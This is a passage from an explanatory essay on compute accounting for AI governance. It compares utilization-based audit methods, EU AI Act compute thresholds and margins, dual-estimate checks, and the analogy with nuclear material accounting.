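The auditor deliberately assumes a high MFU. At 45 percent, the declared run accounts for 18.7 million of the 24 million hours, which leaves 22 percent unexplained. If no developer could have exceeded 45 percent, the unexplained hours will include any spent on hidden work, but they will also include any that an honest developer wasted.

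The formula has no separate term for failures and restarts, so the assumed MFU has to be an end-to-end figure. Otherwise, downtime will look like undeclared work too. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the auditor check the peak throughput against known reference chips, or even scan the chip's circuits, because the manufacturer and the developer might collude.

Option B counts arithmetic instead. The auditor estimates hardware FLOP from sensor readings such as power draw, erring on the high side, and limits how much of it the declared work can explain:

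hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × assumed ratio of HFU to MFU

A low ratio is the cautious choice here, and a ratio of 1 is the strictest because it allows for no repeated work. In the example, a ratio of 1 would leave 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, as much as the threshold in the EU's AI Act, even though the developer did nothing wrong. A ratio of 4/3 would leave nothing unexplained. Idle chips don't affect the result because they do no arithmetic.

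Option C compares what sensors recorded with what the declared program should have produced:

accelerator-hours accounted for = accelerator-hours whose physical signature matches verified work

A physical signature is a pattern over time in measurements such as power draw or data traffic. For instance, pretraining repeats the same kind of step every few seconds, so its power use tends to rise and fall at regular intervals. Neither the auditor nor the developer would need to know the MFU to find the expected pattern. The auditor could run the declared program on similar chips in a secure cluster, or the developer might be able to calculate the pattern.

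Options A and C work well together. If a developer finds a way to train faster than the auditor thought possible, Option A will miss the hours saved, but the faster program may have a different signature, which Option C could detect. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might save time without changing the signature, and they want researchers to test whether this is feasible. Reinforcement learning makes Option C harder to apply even when everybody is honest. In the run that He and colleagues studied, the average rollout grew tenfold within 320 steps, so the auditor would need to update the expected signature periodically.

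### Why efficient training can conflict with a limit on repeated work

Options A and B both assume the worst about the developer, but in training their worst cases can't both be true. Option A assumes the software reached the highest possible MFU. Option B, with a ratio of 1, assumes the chips repeated no computation. But developers often reach the highest MFU by repeating part of the forward pass. Recomputation frees memory, so the developer can process more text at once on each chip or divide the model among fewer chips. This can save more time than the extra arithmetic takes.

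Suppose that a model trains at an MFU of 45 percent and an HFU of 60 percent with full recomputation. Without recomputation, the developer has to spread the model over more chips, and both figures are 38 percent. The slower version, without recomputation, passes Option B with a ratio of 1, but an auditor who applies Option A with an MFU of 45 percent will find 16 percent of the hours unexplained. The faster version passes the same Option A test, but an auditor who applies Option B will find 25 percent of the arithmetic unexplained.

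The conflict is smaller if the fastest version needs little recomputation. The selective method in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* had an HFU less than 3 percent above its MFU, so a ratio of 1.03 would have been enough.

Baker and colleagues propose that developers agree in advance to a limit on the ratio, so that the auditor would no longer have to guess how much repetition is normal. They note that a limit of exactly 1 would make training substantially less efficient.

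For inference, the proposal treats HFU as equal to MFU by default, because there is no backward pass that would require the chips to repeat earlier calculations. This makes Option B easier to apply and would simplify audits of rollout generation, but real software can do extra arithmetic. Padding can multiply the arithmetic several times over when batches are small, and Beam's serving software reprocessed whole conversations whenever the model's weights changed. Assuming a ratio of 1 between HFU and MFU would make both look like hidden work.

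### When an honest developer fails

Low utilization is common enough that a strict audit would raise many false alarms. NVIDIA reviewed its own clusters and found an average training MFU of about 20 percent. An auditor who assumed an MFU of 45 percent would find 56 percent of those teams' hours apparently unaccounted for.

The auditor could tolerate some unexplained hours, but it is hard to set the limit. Suppose 45 percent is the best utilization anyone could achieve with a certain model and cluster, and honest developers are spread evenly between 30 and 45 percent. To pass all of them, the auditor has to tolerate a third of the hours being unexplained, and the most skilled developer could use that third for something else. If the auditor tolerates only a sixth, half of the honest developers fail.

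Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor assume an MFU that developers can achieve in practice, not a large overestimate. If a developer still falls short of that MFU, the auditor could provide technical help, perhaps for a fee, since the developer would save money by running more efficiently.

They admit that this means handing over technology, which could be politically awkward between rival states. But they consider the gain limited, because an MFU of around 50 percent is already common in training and help could at most double it.

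Helping a developer raise its utilization from 20 to 45 percent would let it do 2.25 times as much training on the same chips. A state that joined an agreement to restrain a rival's AI development might not accept that increase in exchange for a more precise audit. The 50 percent figure is also optimistic compared with recent published runs such as Beam's and DeepSeek-V3's.

Some developers also have good reasons to run their chips at low utilization. For example, a service that must answer its users quickly can't wait to collect a large batch of requests. Technical help would be no use here, because the developer has chosen fast responses over throughput. Baker and colleagues hope that sensors could identify such cases, or that customers could confirm how fast the service responds.

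### The 30 percent margin in the European rules

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to estimate the training compute of a particular model and notify the European Commission if that compute exceeds, or will exceed, 10²⁵ FLOP. It doesn't require anyone to account for a whole cluster.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate compute, as long as the result is, in their best judgment, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission explains that precise figures can be hard to get, for example when training isn't finished. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

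The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not the true one. If a developer reports 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. If a developer uses HFU where it should have used MFU, in a run with full recomputation, its estimate will be a third too high, but the error is only 25 percent of the reported figure, so the estimate is still acceptable. This mistake would be easy to make because the guidelines' hardware formula uses "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind, even though the guidelines say that recomputation need not count toward training compute.

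An example in the Commission's guidelines shows how wrong an assumed utilization can be. The unnamed "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Assuming 50 percent utilization, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6ND formula, a model of this size would need about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the highest number given for any other model in the Commission's list, 36 trillion. If Model H was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, its utilization was about 16 percent, and the Commission's estimate is three times too high.

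The Commission used these examples to justify a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which it generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose. Model H would exceed that threshold even at 16 percent utilization, so the error might not change its classification. In an account of a cluster, the same error would remove two thirds of the compute attributed to the model.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives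 the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes requests about security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and summaries of training data, but none about training compute. It is therefore still unclear how strictly the Commission will apply the 30 percent margin.

### Comparing a developer's two estimates

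Erben and colleagues propose checking reported compute by having the developer submit two estimates, one based on its hardware and the other on the model's parameters and data. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. According to earlier research they cite, honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. Their study was written for the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the European Commission's position.

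The factor of 2 is only a rough limit. Erben and colleagues include a plot of 23 pairs of estimates, which differ by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. If the 0.68 is a standard deviation, about one pair in six could differ by more than a factor of 2. Differences by a factor of 2 to 10 are inconclusive, and the regulator could then ask the developer to justify the inputs or make a third estimate from the energy that training consumed.

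To get a single number for the threshold, the study suggests the harmonic mean:

combined estimate = 2xy ÷ (x + y)

The combined estimate can never be more than twice the smaller estimate. If x is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and y is 5 × 10²⁵, the combined estimate is about 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, even though y is ten times x. A regulator would have to look at the gap between the two estimates before accepting the average.

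Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the information for both. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the information directly. They propose other ways to find undeclared training runs, such as identifying the largest customers of cloud companies and keeping a map of large clusters.

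These margins suit a reporting threshold but would be much too wide for detecting undeclared work. If 100,000 H100s ran for a year at 40 percent utilization, they would do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A 30 percent margin on that total would be 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B nearly ten times. With a margin of a factor of 10, the undeclared work could be nine times as large as the declared work.

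A threshold rule also leaves out a lot of what a cluster does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers need not count evaluations, failed experiments, recomputation or the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. They do have to count the generation of training data that isn't public, including samples they discard. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. (Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data altogether.)

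### Does unknown utilization defeat compute accounting?

A skeptic could make the following argument:

1. Honest utilization varies threefold.
2. The auditor can't tell which value is true for a particular cluster.
3. The auditor therefore has to accept every value in the range.
4. The slack that this leaves is large enough to hide work that matters.

If all four statements are true, compute accounting can't rule out undeclared work. None is entirely true, but some are much closer to true than others.

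Honest developers' utilization varies threefold, from 20 to 60 percent, across language-model training in general. An auditor who knows the model and the chips can rule out much of that range.

A skeptic can reply that better software might have raised utilization well above the developer's own record, and that the chip time for a fixed number of long rollouts can vary nearly fourfold. A threefold range therefore probably overstates the uncertainty for pretraining on a known cluster and understates it for reinforcement learning.

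An auditor who has only the developer's paperwork can't tell which utilization value is true. Counters on the chips put the auditor in a much better position, but a skeptic can answer that they measure how fast the chips ran, not how fast the declared work could have run.

A developer cannot hide pretraining by claiming low utilization, because a large run would show up in the hardware counters however efficient the developer was. The claim mostly works for hiding reinforcement learning, which barely affects the counters. The auditor then has to go back to counting hours, but the number of hours the declared work needed depends on the attainable utilization, which no instrument can measure.

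Whether the auditor has to accept every value in the range is a policy decision, so assuming that the auditor must is the weakest step in the argument. An agreement can require the developer to explain unusually low utilization, as Option A does in effect. Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

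Baker and colleagues list several ways an auditor could respond to ambiguous evidence besides accepting or rejecting a declaration. The auditor could ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, or investigate the suspicious cluster more closely by checking a larger sample of its work. If doubts remain, inspectors could see more of the developer's information than they normally would. In extreme cases, the cluster could be switched off during the investigation. The parties could also impose partial penalties, so that a developer can't get away with a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

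Frequent false alarms would make these responses burdensome, because each investigation takes time and may expose trade secrets. If auditors examine 50 clusters a year and one of the developers is hiding something, a test that flags 90 percent of violators and 20 percent of honest developers will produce about 11 alarms a year, of which on average fewer than one will be real. After a few years of this, the parties might well agree to a more lenient test, and the skeptic would be right in practice, if not in principle. Technical help and better estimates of attainable utilization matter largely because they reduce false alarms.

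Whether the gap between claimed and attainable utilization is large enough to matter depends on the size of the cluster and on what the agreement prohibits. On 1,000 H100s, a gap of 10 percentage points amounts to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, well below the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a hidden job that violates the agreement, and they propose whistleblower programs and interviews in addition to technical checks. They concede that nobody knows how well these would work, since much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

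Skeptics of auditing by accelerator-hours have a strong case on the largest clusters. Training Llama 3.1 405B at 45 percent utilization would take about 24 million accelerator-hours, or 2.7 percent of what 100,000 H100s supply in a year. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Beam's would take about 16 million, or 1.8 percent. To rule out a hidden job from hours alone, an auditor would have to account for more than 97 percent of the cluster's time in the first case and more than 98 percent in the second. If the operator claimed 40 percent utilization but could attain 45, that difference alone would leave 11 percent of the time unexplained.

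### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors also have to draw conclusions from accounts that don't quite balance. A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder can't count it piece by piece. The operator measures what was there at the start of a period, what came in, what went out, and what is there at the end:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock

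The imbalance is rarely zero, even at a plant with honest operators, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore compare the imbalance with σ, the standard error they expect from the measurements. An imbalance of 0.5σ is unremarkable, but one of 4σ needs an explanation.

The same reasoning shows how large a loss has to be before inspectors can reliably detect it. If they raise the alarm at 1.64σ, measurement error alone will trigger it about 5 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.64σ above the alarm level:

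smallest reliably detectable loss ≈ 3.3σ

In the earlier example of combined errors, the auditor's estimate of attainable utilization had a standard error of about 15 percent. By this rule, the auditor could reliably detect hidden work only if it took at least roughly half of the cluster's hours. To find a job that takes 1.8 percent of the hours, the auditor would need a standard error of about 0.55 percent.

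Large nuclear plants have a similar problem of scale. Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and σ is 1 percent of that, or 80 kilograms. The smallest reliably detectable loss is then about 260 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so more than 30 bombs' worth could be missing without the balance reliably revealing it. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and more frequent measurements. Imprecise accounts can still be useful when combined with other checks.

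Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the IAEA's, which separates checking that a declaration is correct from checking that it is complete. They also argue that compute is easier to account for than the other inputs to AI development. Data and algorithms take up very little physical space, and electricity has many other uses, whereas AI chips are specialized and fill large buildings. Compute is also easier to account for than plutonium in a liquid in one respect, because inspectors can count chips one by one and a chip can't supply more than 24 accelerator-hours a day.

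Errors in compute accounting differ from those in nuclear accounting. At an honest nuclear plant with well-calibrated instruments, the imbalance should average close to zero. Under Option A, an honest developer nearly always has unexplained hours, because real training falls short of the assumed efficiency. The auditor would have to subtract a normal amount of waste before looking for anything suspicious, and that amount depends on the developer's skill and choices. Nobody can train a frontier model a hundred times with different teams to find out how efficient it could have been, whereas inspectors can test a scale's accuracy by weighing a known sample repeatedly.

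Inspectors can also remeasure plutonium. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a new physical inventory, which is slow and costly but can resolve them. Past accelerator-hours leave nothing to remeasure. An auditor can rerun the declared program to see what it can do now, but that doesn't establish what the chips were doing earlier.

A model trained in a hidden job is also harder to find than missing plutonium, which is radioactive and has to be stored and guarded. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes in BF16, so its owner can fit it on an ordinary disk drive and copy it.

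Finally, nuclear inspectors know how small a loss they have to detect because physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but there is no fixed amount of compute that makes an AI system dangerous. Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. An agreement would therefore have to revise the amount of hidden compute it considers dangerous, probably downward. Each time it halved that amount, auditors would have to halve σ to keep the same chance of detecting it.
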